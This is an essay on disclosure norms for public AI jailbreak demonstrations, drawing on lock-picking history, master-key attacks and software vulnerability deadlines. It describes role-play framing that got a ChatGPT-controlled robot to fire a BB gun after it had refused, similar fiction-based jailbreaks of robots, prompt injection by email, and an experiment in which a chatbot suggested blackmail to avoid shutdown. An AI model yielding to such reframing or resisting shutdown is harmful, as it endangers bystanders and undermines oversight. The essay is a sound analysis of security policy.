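# Showing AI jailbreaks to mass audiences: disclosure norms, precedents and evidence

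## What a public jailbreak demonstration shows

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, meaning the training, filters, monitoring and account rules its maker uses to prevent misuse. People have been trying to jailbreak chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They publish what they find in research papers, chat groups, social media posts, and videos that reach people with no background in the subject. People disagree about how much such a video should reveal. Some jailbreakers want to show the full method, others think the finder should tell the company first, and still others would show the system failing but withhold the method.

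### The InsideAI robot video

In late 2025 InsideAI, a YouTube channel that runs what it presents as social experiments with AI, posted a video titled "ChatGPT in a real robot does what experts warned". In its best-known scene, a humanoid robot called Max holds a BB gun. According to PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots*, the body appears to be a Unitree G1, which costs about $28,000, and ChatGPT ran it while a human helped to send the commands. The presenter asked Max to shoot him, and Max declined. He then threatened to turn off AI for good, including Max, unless it fired, but Max declined again and cited its safety features. When he reframed the request as role-play, the robot raised the gun and shot him in the chest.

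The clip was already circulating on social media when Al Bawaba's *Man asks Robot to shoot him!* (2025) covered it on 15 December. Six days later, *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* (Lam, 2025) reported that the video had more than one million views. Viewers reacted with both alarm and jokes. At least some of them had noticed how the presenter's trick worked. In the comments collected in NDTV's *YouTuber's AI Robot Safety Test Turns Shocking*, one viewer concluded that people should learn how to prompt, and another joked about a variation on the trick.

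If the footage is what it appears to be, a ChatGPT-run system once refused a request and then carried out the same request when it was framed differently. One case can disprove a claim that the safeguards always hold, but it doesn't show how often they fail, especially since the channel chose the scenario, cast the chatbot as the presenter's "AI best friend", and decided which take to put online. Max's assurance that it could never hurt the presenter is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a chatbot's account of its own safety features is generated text and may not match anything its maker built.

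In *ChatGPT gladly shoots a YouTuber, overriding safety protocols with minimal manipulation*, Buckley noted complaints on social media that the host and the robot never appear in the same shot of the InsideAI video, so someone else could have fired the pellet. In NYU Tandon's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, Ludovic Righetti, an associate professor there, said of a Tesla promotional video that when no single shot covers a whole task, that usually suggests the robot does it badly, and that scientific papers in robotics always require uncut footage. Buckley thought the InsideAI video would still show how easily chatbots go off track even if the channel had staged the shot, but a staged shot is not evidence about ChatGPT, and the general point needs other support.

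*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests that Barez and colleagues ran on a range of AI-controlled robots, using text prompts and without tampering with the hardware. The robots rejected plainly malicious commands but stopped refusing when the researchers presented the request as fiction. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds of people as the best places for an explosive device. The article gives no success rates, but it reports the same weakness that the video appears to show, and in more than one robot.

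News coverage also altered the finding. In the dialogue PC Gamer printed, the threat to switch off AI failed and only the role-play worked. Lam described the two as a single change of tactics, so a reader could easily conclude that the robot fired to save itself. Lam then quoted Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the director of the French Center for AI Safety, on AI systems that might copy themselves across the internet, a danger for which the BB gun demonstration provides no evidence.

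It is unclear whether the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the BB-gun video. FLI's website lists a video with nearly the same title, *ChatGPT in a robot does exactly what experts warned* (2025), but it is dated 9 October, two months before the press took up the BB-gun clip, and is probably a different video. It also appears under "Recent videos from FLI" on the page for FLI's *AI Made a Movie About Its Own Future* (2025), and neither page mentions InsideAI or any funding. FLI does pay creators, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that it had funded 30 projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The terms of FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* require recipients to disclose the support, but the programme's page does not name them.

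### What a jailbreak gets past

A deployed chatbot usually has several layers of safeguards. After training the model on huge amounts of text, the company trains it further to refuse certain requests. It may also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Finally, the company can monitor use over time and close the accounts of people who break its rules. OpenAI did this to an engineer known online as STS 3D, who had connected ChatGPT to a rifle that could aim and fire. A video of the rifle went viral, though the project was not a jailbreak. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* that the company said it had spotted the violation itself and told him to stop.

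Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, lack most of these layers. The maker cannot monitor or update the copies people are running, so a jailbreak that works on such a model today will work on the same files in ten years. Robots could have an extra layer, and Barez wants it to consist of physical limits that do not depend on the chatbot's judgment, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and an emergency brake. Such a brake would still work after a jailbreak.

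Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak gets one kind of forbidden answer, or works only in one setting. With a universal jailbreak, a single prompt or procedure works across a wide range of harmful requests, including subjects its finder may never have tried. The InsideAI exchange involved one request in one scene, so it is evidence of a narrow jailbreak at most.

Companies also defend some subjects better than others. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a research group that stress-tests leading models for developers and governments. He told The Guardian (*Meet the AI Jailbreakers*, 2026) that getting highly dangerous material out of a leading model might take his specialists several days, while less troubling material takes a few minutes of clever prompting. He attributed the difference to how much effort companies put into each domain. A viewer who watches a chatbot agree to fire a BB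 gun therefore learns very little about how hard it would be to get help with a biological weapon.

Videos and headlines often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, which is a different attack. In a jailbreak the user attacks the safeguards, while in prompt injection a third party hijacks an assistant that is working for the user, typically by hiding instructions in something the assistant will read. For example, if someone asks an assistant to summarise their email, a stranger's message could contain text that makes it forward private files. The victim of prompt injection is the user, who can respond to a warning by taking precautions, such as giving the assistant less access. The possible victims of a jailbreak are mostly people outside the conversation, who can do little with a warning except press the company or the government to act.

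### Five levels of detail

Two videos about the same jailbreak can give away very different amounts. It helps to separate five levels.

1. The audience learns only that a failure exists. Gleave told The Guardian that FAR.AI had sent the leading AI companies dozens of detailed jailbreak reports over a couple of years. A reader of the article finds out that the reports exist, and could not reproduce anything in them.

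2. The audience sees a redacted output: the model complies, and the publisher blurs or cuts the dangerous part. Clear examples are hard to find. One that comes close is an X post of August 2025 by Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, about OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The text of the post, as Dataconomy (2025) reproduced it, names a drug, a firebomb, a nerve agent and malware, and contains no instructions for any of them. Whether such a post belongs at this level depends on the pictures that go with it. If a reader can make out the instructions in a screenshot, the post has given away the output itself.

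3. The audience learns the general kind of technique. Barez's article is an example. It tells readers that fictional framing defeated the robots' refusals, and leaves out the prompts.

4. The audience gets the working method, meaning the prompt or procedure that lets someone else repeat the jailbreak. In early 2023 Alex Albert set up a website, Jailbreak Chat, where, as Fortune (2023) described it, visitors could try one another's prompts, add their own and vote them up or down. The InsideAI video is at this level too, since the presenter speaks his prompts aloud on camera.

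5. The audience gets the harmful output itself. The Guardian printed a mild specimen. David McCarthy, who runs a Discord server of almost 9,000 jailbreakers, asked one of his jailbroken models to sum up the journalist interviewing him, and the paper published the insult that came back.

These levels measure how much a publisher reveals, not how dangerous the result is. The insult in The Guardian hurt nobody. The InsideAI exchange reveals a complete method, but its uplift (what it lets attackers do that they couldn't do with the tools they already had) is probably close to zero because, as PC Gamer pointed out, role-play tricks are about as old as public chatbots. PC Gamer printed the whole dialogue on the grounds that the steps leading up to a result always matter. That was reasonable, because without those steps readers could not have seen that the threat failed and the role-play worked.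 Which of the last two levels is more dangerous also depends on the jailbreak. One legible answer from a narrow jailbreak may reveal everything the method could have produced, whereas the method behind a universal jailbreak is far more useful to an attacker than any single answer.

Pliny's posts vary in how much they disclose. Pliny is known for announcing on X, often within a day or so of a model's release, that the model's safeguards have failed. Each announcement includes a "jailbreak alert", the names of the company and the model, and a list of forbidden things the model has produced, usually with screenshots. Pliny has often published the working prompts as well, but withheld a method in July 2026. There is also a Discord community, which Pliny told VentureBeat began with a handful of Twitter friends who set one another challenges.

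A post of this kind is good evidence that a model's refusals can fail, but much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for worst-case misuse in biology and cyberattack, and its safety advisers concluded that even then it did not cross the company's high-risk threshold. OpenAI was judging its own product and may have been wrong, but a list that includes a nerve agent does not refute its conclusion. Someone with the right training would have to check whether the model's instructions were correct and whether they went beyond what is already available in a library.

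The levels describe how much a finder reveals. Computer security has established terms for the separate choice of when to reveal it and to whom first. Full disclosure means publishing a flaw and how to exploit it to everyone, without waiting for a fix. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker privately first, then publishing after a fix or a deadline. Some jailbreakers only report privately. Valen Tagliabue, a psychologist by background whom The Guardian profiled, sends his results securely to the companies, which pay him well.

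### What video adds

A research paper or a security mailing list reaches people who went looking for it, and many of them can judge what they read. A video on YouTube or TikTok reaches whoever the platform recommends it to, and that audience can be much larger. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with an established YouTuber drew 1.6 million. Those videos were about AI risk in general, but jailbreak demonstrations spread on the same platforms.

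Most people who see a public jailbreak demonstration cannot tell a narrow jailbreak from a universal one, or a single recorded attempt from a measured failure rate. The video's maker has little reason to explain the difference, because videos earn money by attracting attention. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told an audience of creators that his video on an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot had suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown, flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views.

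InsideAI also earns money from its videos. Video Highlight's *ChatGPT in a kids robot does exactly what experts warned* reproduces the description of another InsideAI video, about a chatbot in a children's toy. The description opens with a discount offer from the software company NordVPN and lists a 90-second advertisement in a video of about sixteen minutes. Sponsorship does not make a demonstration false, but it does give the channel an incentive to show the take in which the robot fires rather than any in which it refused, and viewers cannot tell whether there were any refusals.

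Deleting a jailbreak video does not remove the copies already made of it. YouTube's rules allow it to take down some videos, and creators can delete their own, but by late December 2025 the BB-gun scene was on X as a short clip, news sites had embedded the footage, and PC Gamer had printed the full dialogue. Those copies hardly matter because the role-play trick was already widely known. Copies showing a new method would matter a great deal because, as The Guardian notes, a jailbreak prompt generally keeps working until the company considers it enough of a problem to patch.

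## The case for showing the method in full

People who publish working jailbreaks know they cannot take them back, but they think the public gains more than it loses. Locksmiths had published most of this argument by 1853, and computer security researchers later adopted it, so locks are a good example of how it works and where it is weak.

### Hobbs and the London locks

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London in 1851 to represent Day & Newell, an American lock maker, at the Great Exhibition. Two English firms, Chubb and Bramah, made locks that were widely believed to be unpickable. Churchill (2015) recounts in *The spectacle of security* that Bramah had kept a padlock in its Piccadilly shop window for decades, with a notice offering 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool that opened it.

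Hobbs told a group of scientific men at the Exhibition that English locks were easy to pick, and he opened a Chubb lock in front of them within minutes. When people who had not been there questioned the test, he wrote to Chubb that he would try another of its locks the next day, on a vault door in Westminster. Nobody from the firm came. *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, by Hobbs and Dodd, reports that eleven witnesses signed a letter stating that he opened the lock in 25 minutes and then relocked it in seven, without damaging it.

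Hobbs took 51 hours over 16 days to open the Bramah padlock. Three arbitrators had sealed it between boards so that he could reach only the keyhole, and they awarded him the money. Bramah paid under protest, complaining that nobody had watched Hobbs at work and that he had screwed his apparatus to the wood around the lock, which a burglar could not have done to an iron door without being noticed. The firm also said that the padlock was about forty years old and worse than the ones it now sold.

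Hobbs opened both locks in roughly the same way. He put pressure on the mechanism as though to open it, felt which moving part was holding it back, shifted that part until it came free, and went on to the next. A Bramah lock could have millions of combinations, but a picker who worked on one part at a time did not have to try them all. The technique was not new in England. A lecturer named Ainger had described it in the *Encyclopædia Britannica* nearly twenty years earlier, but hardly anyone had noticed.

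Hobbs's lock-picking drew wide attention. Churchill found a writer in The Times who worried in July 1851 that the taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong people, and some journalists left Hobbs's method out of their reports to avoid instructing burglars. Chubb was still writing to the press in 1890 to dispute its defeat.

The *Rudimentary Treatise* (1853) directly answered the worry about burglars. George Dodd compiled it from material Hobbs supplied, and Charles Tomlinson edited it. Hobbs, who by then was selling his own locks in England, corrected every sheet, so the book is partly one competitor's account of the quarrel, though its argument does not depend on who makes it.

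Hobbs and Dodd wrote that burglars "know already much more than we can teach them". They argued that if a lock is weaker than its reputation, dishonest people will probably be the first to exploit it, so honest owners lose most from silence. They compared this to the recent scandal over adulterated milk in London. Timid people had feared that describing the dairymen's methods would teach others to adulterate milk, but the milkmen already knew how, and only the customers learned anything. Hobbs and Dodd also expected open discussion to lead to better locks by giving inventors a problem to work on. The French naturalist Réaumur had made a similar argument in a treatise on locks that appeared in 1767. He asked whether he was giving lessons to thieves, and replied that thieves were already better at opening doors than he was.

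Hobbs and Dodd mostly followed their own advice, and printed drawings of the lock-picking tools with a step-by-step account of their use. But in one footnote, they declined to explain how a skilled thief who could sometimes get at an open lock would copy its key, because they thought it unwise to publish. Edmund Denison had designed a lock with an extra safeguard against such a thief, and he offered to explain the safeguard privately to manufacturers.

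### Blaze and the master key

Matt Blaze, a security researcher at AT&T Labs, restarted the debate in January 2003. Many offices, schools and apartment buildings use master-keyed locks, where each door has its own key and a master key opens all of them. Blaze (2003) showed in *Cryptology and Physical Security* that anyone with one ordinary key and access to the lock it opened could work out the master key.

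The method works because a pin in such a lock accepts two heights, the ordinary key's and the master's, regardless of the other pins. An attacker can therefore make test keys that differ from the ordinary key at a single pin, and learn about that pin by seeing whether they turn the lock. A lock with P pins and D possible heights per pin has D to the power of P possible keys, but the attacker needs at most P × (D − 1) tries. With six pins and seven heights, that means at most 36 tries instead of 117,649. With the managers' cooperation, Blaze tested the method on school and business systems that used five brands of lock. He got the master key every time, usually within minutes. The blank keys for one attack cost less than two dollars.

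Blaze (2003) explained in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, a fact sheet for building owners, that he had been quietly sending the details to the lock trade, the police and security specialists since the previous autumn. He went public because the details also seemed to be circulating among criminals, and he did not wait for a fix because no simple one existed. Schwartz (2003) reported in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, a New York Times story, that AT&T sent an alert to police forces across the United States. Schwartz also spoke to Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised the police. Tobias had given the instructions and materials to a 15-year-old in his town, who made a working master key.

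In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) described angry letters from locksmiths about a method he had published. Most said he was a moron, because everyone already knew about the method, and also irresponsible, because it was too dangerous to publish. A few added that it could not possibly work. Blaze thought the two main complaints cancelled each other out.

The claim that "everyone" already knew the technique could mean everyone in the trade. Lloyd Seliber of the lock company Schlage told Schwartz that he taught it to locksmiths and that it had been known for 150 years. Tobias answered that security managers had never heard of it. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, also wrote that any locksmith with the right training knew the technique. He recalled a trade convention in Las Vegas where he and others worked out the hotel's master key from four or five guests' keys. He added that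 explaining the problem to a hotel's management could win a locksmith the contract to replace all the locks, so some customers did hear about the weakness, but individually and from someone selling new locks.

Blaze's more serious reply concerned the customers. He had been told that the trade had known about the attack for over half a century and had chosen not to warn them. Designs that resisted it already existed, but they had nearly disappeared from the market because buyers had no reason to ask for them. Sassaman (2003) gave the other side on a mailing list discussing the story, where a member had asked what good it did to know about a weakness without warning users or fixing it. He replied that the prevailing view in physical security was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face, but he left open whether that view was correct.

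About two decades later, in a post titled *I was recently reminded of this*, Blaze described death threats and a series of guest editorials against him in a trade magazine. He summarized the locksmiths' practical argument that fixing the flaw would be hugely expensive, so everybody was better off if nobody mentioned it. He said he could see their point but rejected it. He conceded that publishing attacks might help criminals, but he thought the benefits outweighed the harm and said he would do nothing differently.

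### What hobby lock pickers allow themselves

People who pick locks for sport share their methods freely, but they have strict rules about which locks they open. The by-laws of TOOOL, The Open Organisation Of Lockpickers, forbid members to pick a lock that belongs to someone else without the owner's explicit permission. Locksport International, another hobby group, calls the same rule "non-negotiable". Schuyler Towne, a competitive picker, tells people not to pick locks that are in use, even with permission, because picking can break them (MIT Center for Civic Media, 2012).

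TOOOL also forbids members to teach anyone they know or suspect would use the skill for crime, according to hamradio.my's *The Open Organisation of Lockpickers*. The instructor of a class can turn such a person away, but someone who posts a video can't control who learns from it. LockPickingLawyer, one of the best-known lock-picking channels on YouTube, opens commercially sold locks on camera and describes what he is doing. Videos like his can still comply with the rule about ownership. One lock maker, Proven Industries, took a creator, Trevor McNally, to court over such videos. There was a more cautious option in 2003, when Blaze told readers of his fact sheet that a security firm had a video of the master-key attack and made it available only to qualified professionals.

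The police have long disliked hobby lockpicking. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *String of clubs making sport of picking locks* (2010), James Pasco of the National Fraternal Order of Police said that it risked educating criminals. Babak Javadi of TOOOL replied that picking takes a lot of time and patience, and that criminals are more likely to use crowbars and saws. Unlike Hobbs and Dodd, who thought in their 1853 book that thieves already knew how to pick locks, Javadi thought that most thieves would not bother to learn. His defence works for a skill that takes months of practice, but not for Blaze's attack, which a teenager managed from written instructions, or for a jailbreak prompt, which a viewer can copy and paste.

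The ownership rule also applies only partly to AI. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and attacks it at home is much like a hobbyist picking their own padlock. But a subscriber who jailbreaks ChatGPT is attacking a service that OpenAI owns and many other people are using at the same time.

### From locks to software

Blaze, in *[IP] Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, a message to a mailing list, said that computer security people had taken the idea of publishing flaws from locksmiths, who had since gone back to keeping secrets. The practice lasted in software, where the Bugtraq mailing list, started in 1993, let people post flaws in detail. They often complained that vendors ignored private reports. The Full Disclosure list followed in 2002 for people who found Bugtraq's moderators too restrictive.

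Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security for a general audience, used Blaze's paper as an example of the same dispute. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, Schneier (2003) argued that before people routinely published software flaws, vendors relied on secrecy instead of spending time and money on fixes, and customers unknowingly bought flawed products. He thought that if publication stopped, software would end up like master-keyed locks, with hundred-year-old flaws that only a few experts and criminals knew about.

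Schneier granted that the case for secrecy is easier to explain to a layman. The SQL Slammer worm had just spread across the internet, and its writer might not have produced it without public information about the flaw it used. Schneier still held that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security. He also had a political reason for openness, because the US government was keeping many of its anti-terrorism measures secret. He argued that citizens who knew nothing about these measures could not judge whether they worked or hold anyone to account for them.

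### Four premises

The argument that runs from Hobbs to Schneier has four premises:

1. Attackers find flaws whether or not anyone publishes them.
2. Users cannot protect themselves against a flaw they have not heard of.
3. Makers fix flaws only when someone puts them under pressure.
4. Only a method that other people can repeat proves that a flaw is real.

Jailbreakers who publish openly can make the same arguments about chatbots. The best known is Pliny the Liberator, who has often posted working prompts. Members of David McCarthy's Discord server do the same on a smaller scale, sharing techniques that thousands of others can read. McCarthy's own reasons are closer to Schneier's political reason. He told The Guardian that he does not trust OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that it is important to push back against companies' claims that AI has to be restricted in a particular direction.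 On this view, a jailbreak shows the public what a company has tried to hold back.

Hobbs and Dodd were too confident that thieves already knew how to pick locks. Churchill reports that George Price, a safe maker who looked into the question in the 1850s, found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock. A decade later Price examined 36 recent safe-breakings and found that the thieves had picked the lock in only two. The gang behind the 1855 railway bullion robbery got past Chubb locks with copied keys. Burglars either did not know Hobbs's technique or had no use for it. But the same evidence counts against the critics in The Times, because years of publicity had apparently not taught burglars to pick locks.

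The premise that criminals already know the method has better support for master keys. Schneier cited a thief who made his own master key to a set of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole jewels worth A$1.5 million. Blaze later found a 1987 message to a private mailing list that described a method similar to his. Some evidence supports the premise for AI too. The Guardian reported that people on darknet forums sell access to jailbroken models, and that 30,000 people entered a public jailbreaking competition, HackAPrompt, within a year. With that many people trying, an easy trick will not stay secret for long, but a difficult one might. Valen Tagliabue, who won HackAPrompt, sometimes needs days or weeks to jailbreak the latest models, and he combines techniques from a stock of hundreds. Someone who finds such a jailbreak cannot assume that criminals have it too.

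The claim that users need to know is hard to dispute, at least for locks. Blaze suggested several steps building owners could take immediately, such as keeping keys in a locked cabinet instead of relying on a master key, or putting different floors on separate master systems. FacilitiesNet's *Key Control Gains New Urgency* passed his warning on to building managers. Schneier pointed out that some customers would have given up master keys even if no better lock had existed.

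However, the people at risk often don't choose the locks. A student in a dormitory, for example, has no say. Seliber told Schwartz that builders often had instructions to skip better key control to save money, even though it would have added only 1 to 2 percent to the cost of each door. The gap between the people at risk and the people who choose the protection is wider with jailbreaks, because most possible victims don't use the chatbot at all. Businesses that build products on top of a chatbot could use a published prompt to test them, and McCarthy runs a class that teaches security professionals to do this. The need for such testing is a good reason to give those businesses the method, but a weak reason to put it on YouTube.

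Locks provide good evidence that makers respond to pressure. Long before Hobbs, a man advertised in the newspapers that he would open Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys. Hobbs and Dodd quote Ainger's account that within days or weeks, a Bramah employee named Russell had devised a change to the mechanism that made picking much harder. That change was still slowing Hobbs down in 1851. After Hobbs's success, Bramah corrected the faults he had exposed, and Chubb brought out three improved locks. For one of the improvements, Chubb bought the rights to a design that another inventor had patented in 1846, so the remedy had been available for five years before Hobbs embarrassed the firm. The Britannica article had revealed the technique without any comparable effect, which suggests that the demonstration moved the makers more than the information did.

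This kind of pressure can also lead makers to work on the wrong problem. Churchill found that lock patents surged in the 1850s, partly because of a change in patent law, and that the value of Chubb's sales roughly doubled over the decade. Meanwhile, the firms neglected the design of their safes. In 1865 a gang robbed a jeweller in Cornhill, in the City of London, by hammering wedges into the frame of his safe and wrenching the door open without touching the lock. An AI company could make a similar mistake by blocking the exact exchange that went viral without fixing the underlying weakness.

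Makers sometimes act without public pressure. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told The Guardian that companies usually work hard to fix what his group reports, as long as the fix is straightforward and does not seriously damage the product. But his group already works with the developers. The Guardian found that independent jailbreakers have sometimes struggled to reach the companies at all, so the claim that makers act only under public pressure describes these outsiders' position fairly well.

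The last premise, about proof, has the clearest limits, but doubts do grow when nobody else can repeat a result. Bramah could dispute its defeat because Hobbs had worked alone, and viewers of the InsideAI video could suspect that someone off camera had fired the BB gun. The teenager's key answered the locksmiths who thought Blaze's method could not work much better than anything Blaze could have written. Publishing a chatbot prompt has a further benefit. A model may refuse a prompt one minute and accept it the next, and other people can run a published prompt many times to see how often it succeeds.

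But a few competent people are enough to check a result. Hobbs had eleven witnesses in Westminster and three arbitrators in Piccadilly, and none of them needed the newspapers to print his technique. Tobias confirmed Blaze's attack with one teenager. The need for proof is a reason to give the method to independent testers, but not to a million viewers.

### Locks and models already in use

An owner cannot replace a lock on the day somebody publishes a way to open it. The padlock that Hobbs picked was forty years old, and many locks of that age must have stayed on their doors long after 1851. Blaze himself acknowledged that changing the locks of a whole building is expensive and can take a long time. Until the work is finished, all the old locks remain exposed, and an attacker needs only a file and a few blank keys.

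Blaze told Schwartz that there was no way to warn honest people without also alerting criminals. Since nobody can tell whether the criminals already know, he said, publication at least gives both sides the same information. He could also point out that locksmiths had kept the secret for generations without replacing anything, so silence had only prolonged the exposure.

This argument is persuasive for master keys. Blaze had already spent months warning people in private, the details had begun to leak, and owners could take some precautions without buying new locks. But because he gave a private warning first, his example does not show that a finder should skip one. "Equal footing" also overstates the defenders' position, since attackers can act the same afternoon while defenders have to find the money for a fix. Owners of Kia and Hyundai cars later faced the same problem when videos showed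 thieves how to start the cars.

A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers is easier to change than a lock, because the company can update it for every user at once. A published jailbreak therefore need not stay useful for years. But finding a change that works is hard. As The Guardian explains, a jailbreak does not exploit one specific fault that an engineer can repair. A company cannot simply ban the word "bomb", which has too many legitimate uses, and an adjustment that helps the model spot suspicious role-play may open another gap elsewhere. If the method is already public, attackers can use it until the company finds a fix.

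The objection is most serious for open-weight models, because a published prompt would keep working against existing copies indefinitely. A defender of publication could reply that there is no fix to wait for, and that anyone deciding whether to use or release such a model should know how easily its safeguards fail. That is true, but those decisions depend on how often the safeguards fail and what the model produces when they do, and a tester can report both without the prompt.

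How much this matters depends on what the prompt gets a model to do. The techniques on McCarthy's server are mostly mild, and he told The Guardian that he had never seen one threatening enough to remove. When asked whether members might use them to do something awful, he said it was possible and he wasn't sure. There is a good case for publishing mild and familiar tricks in full, since attackers have little to gain and other people can check the result. The history of locks offers much less support for publishing a new method that reliably extracts dangerous material, since even Hobbs and Dodd kept one technique to themselves.

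## The case for telling the maker first

Matt Blaze spent months privately warning the lock trade and the police before he published his master-key attack. Software researchers have made such warnings routine through coordinated disclosure. Its supporters can accept Schneier's point that makers need pressure. They think a company that knows the publication date is already under pressure, and that giving attackers the method any earlier only adds to the harm.

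### From private report to publication

The finder writes privately to the company or project that would have to fix the flaw, with enough detail for its engineers to repeat the attack. The company acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and works on a fix. If other makers' products have the same flaw, those makers need a private warning too, because the first company's fix may show attackers how to exploit it. Once the fix is out, the finder publishes the details and gets public credit, and sometimes a payment. If the company misses the deadline for a fix, the finder publishes anyway.

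When several makers share a flaw, a neutral body often helps. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has done this work since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). It takes in reports, arranges fixes with the affected companies and publishes an advisory afterwards, and no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. Vulnerability disclosure also has an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147.

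People in the field have argued even about what to call telling the maker first. Companies used to call it "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Microsoft adopted "coordinated disclosure" in 2010 to avoid that implication, according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*.

### Why the finder sets a deadline

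Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team (Project Zero, 2019) explained that its researchers had worked without deadlines for over a decade, on the theory that the maker should always choose the disclosure date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. A maker loses nothing by waiting if the finder has promised to stay silent until the maker chooses to release a fix.

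Project Zero therefore gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then published it whether or not there was a fix. By July 2025, makers had met that deadline for more than 95 percent of the flaws it reported. When a maker refused to fix something, Project Zero published the details, reasoning that a company that saw no security problem had no grounds to ask for secrecy.

Google (2015) extended the 90-day deadline to its other researchers. It noted that Yahoo used the same deadline and that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers, allowed 120 days. Google also argued that attackers invest considerably more than defenders in finding flaws, so the most skilled attackers often already know about a serious one. Hobbs and Dodd had made a similar argument about burglars, but Google still gave makers a limited period of secrecy. Microsoft (2015) put more weight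 on cooperation, arguing that attackers have fewer opportunities when researchers and makers work together.

Project Zero has adjusted its rule several times. It began offering 14 extra days to makers that had committed to a fix, after cases such as a monthly update that was due two days past the deadline. In 2021 it added time for users to install the fix. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, for example, if a maker releases a fix on day 47, the details come out on day 77.

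Project Zero's 2025 change is the most useful one for a video maker. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but hold back all technical details until later. Willis wanted to alert companies that build on other companies' software, so that they would be ready to pass on the fix. The same kind of notice would tell an audience that a chatbot has a problem, and when to expect the rest of the story, without helping anyone attack the chatbot.

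### Shorter deadlines in 2026

These waiting periods rested on the assumption that a flaw known to one researcher would probably stay private for months. AI models now find software flaws so quickly that a second person may well find the same flaw. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that Project Zero would publish 90 days after each report, with almost no exceptions, and would shorten the wait to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028.

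Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days for installing fixes, because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. It also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with makers over whether each fix counts. It will still track fixes but will publish on the due date regardless.

While Project Zero was drafting the policy, makers objected that a sudden cut in the disclosure period would reveal flaws to attackers while companies were still learning to fix them faster. They also warned that it might lead companies to put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones, or to give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. Project Zero is shortening the period in stages to address these concerns.

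Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the deadline for flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software. From 1 January 2027, makers will have 30 days to deal with serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, down from 90. If a maker does not answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. Anthropic also admitted that some serious flaws it had reported were past its existing deadline and still unpublished, so a written deadline does not guarantee that the finder will keep it. OpenAI's five-stage plan lets software maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (2026).

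Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether serious flaws should have a different deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That is probably right, but severity does affect how much damage attackers can do if the finder publishes before there is a fix. Severity matters even more with jailbreaks, because they can produce anything from an insult to instructions for a nerve agent.

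### The Microsoft disclosures of 2026

Coordinated disclosure is voluntary, and a finder who has fallen out with the maker can ignore it. In April and May 2026, someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published six flaws in Microsoft products, each with working attack code, without telling the company first. The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more* reported that attackers had used the first three in real intrusions and the other three still had no fix in late May.

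On 27 May, Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) condemned the releases and said the company's Digital Crimes Unit would continue to bring cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers read this as a threat. On 1 June, Microsoft said it did not intend to pursue people for publishing their research, and conceded that some of its dealings with researchers had "fallen short".

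Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the case as a reminder of what happens when companies overreach with legal threats or break promises. The dates do not support the point about threats, since all six flaws were public before Microsoft mentioned its crimes unit. The claim about broken promises is harder to judge. In the spring, Nightmare Eclipse accused Microsoft of deleting their account with its security team, withholding payments and removing their name from an advisory.

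In September Nightmare Eclipse revealed himself as Abdelhamid Naceri. According to *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026), he said the dispute was "never about the bounties" and that he had worked on Microsoft's security response team in Germany until the company dismissed him in 2024. Microsoft had accused him of sharing information about a flaw with outsiders but, by his account, never told him which flaw or which outsiders. He also said that a German court had upheld the dismissal. Burnel had only Naceri's side, but if it is accurate, this was mainly an employment dispute, and a better reporting process might not have prevented it.

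By mid-September he had published ten Windows exploits, nearly always within hours of Microsoft's monthly security update, when the next scheduled update was furthest away. Arghire (2026) reported in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* that he also released attacks on those three companies' products that month. These attacks put the companies' users at risk, whatever Microsoft had done to him.

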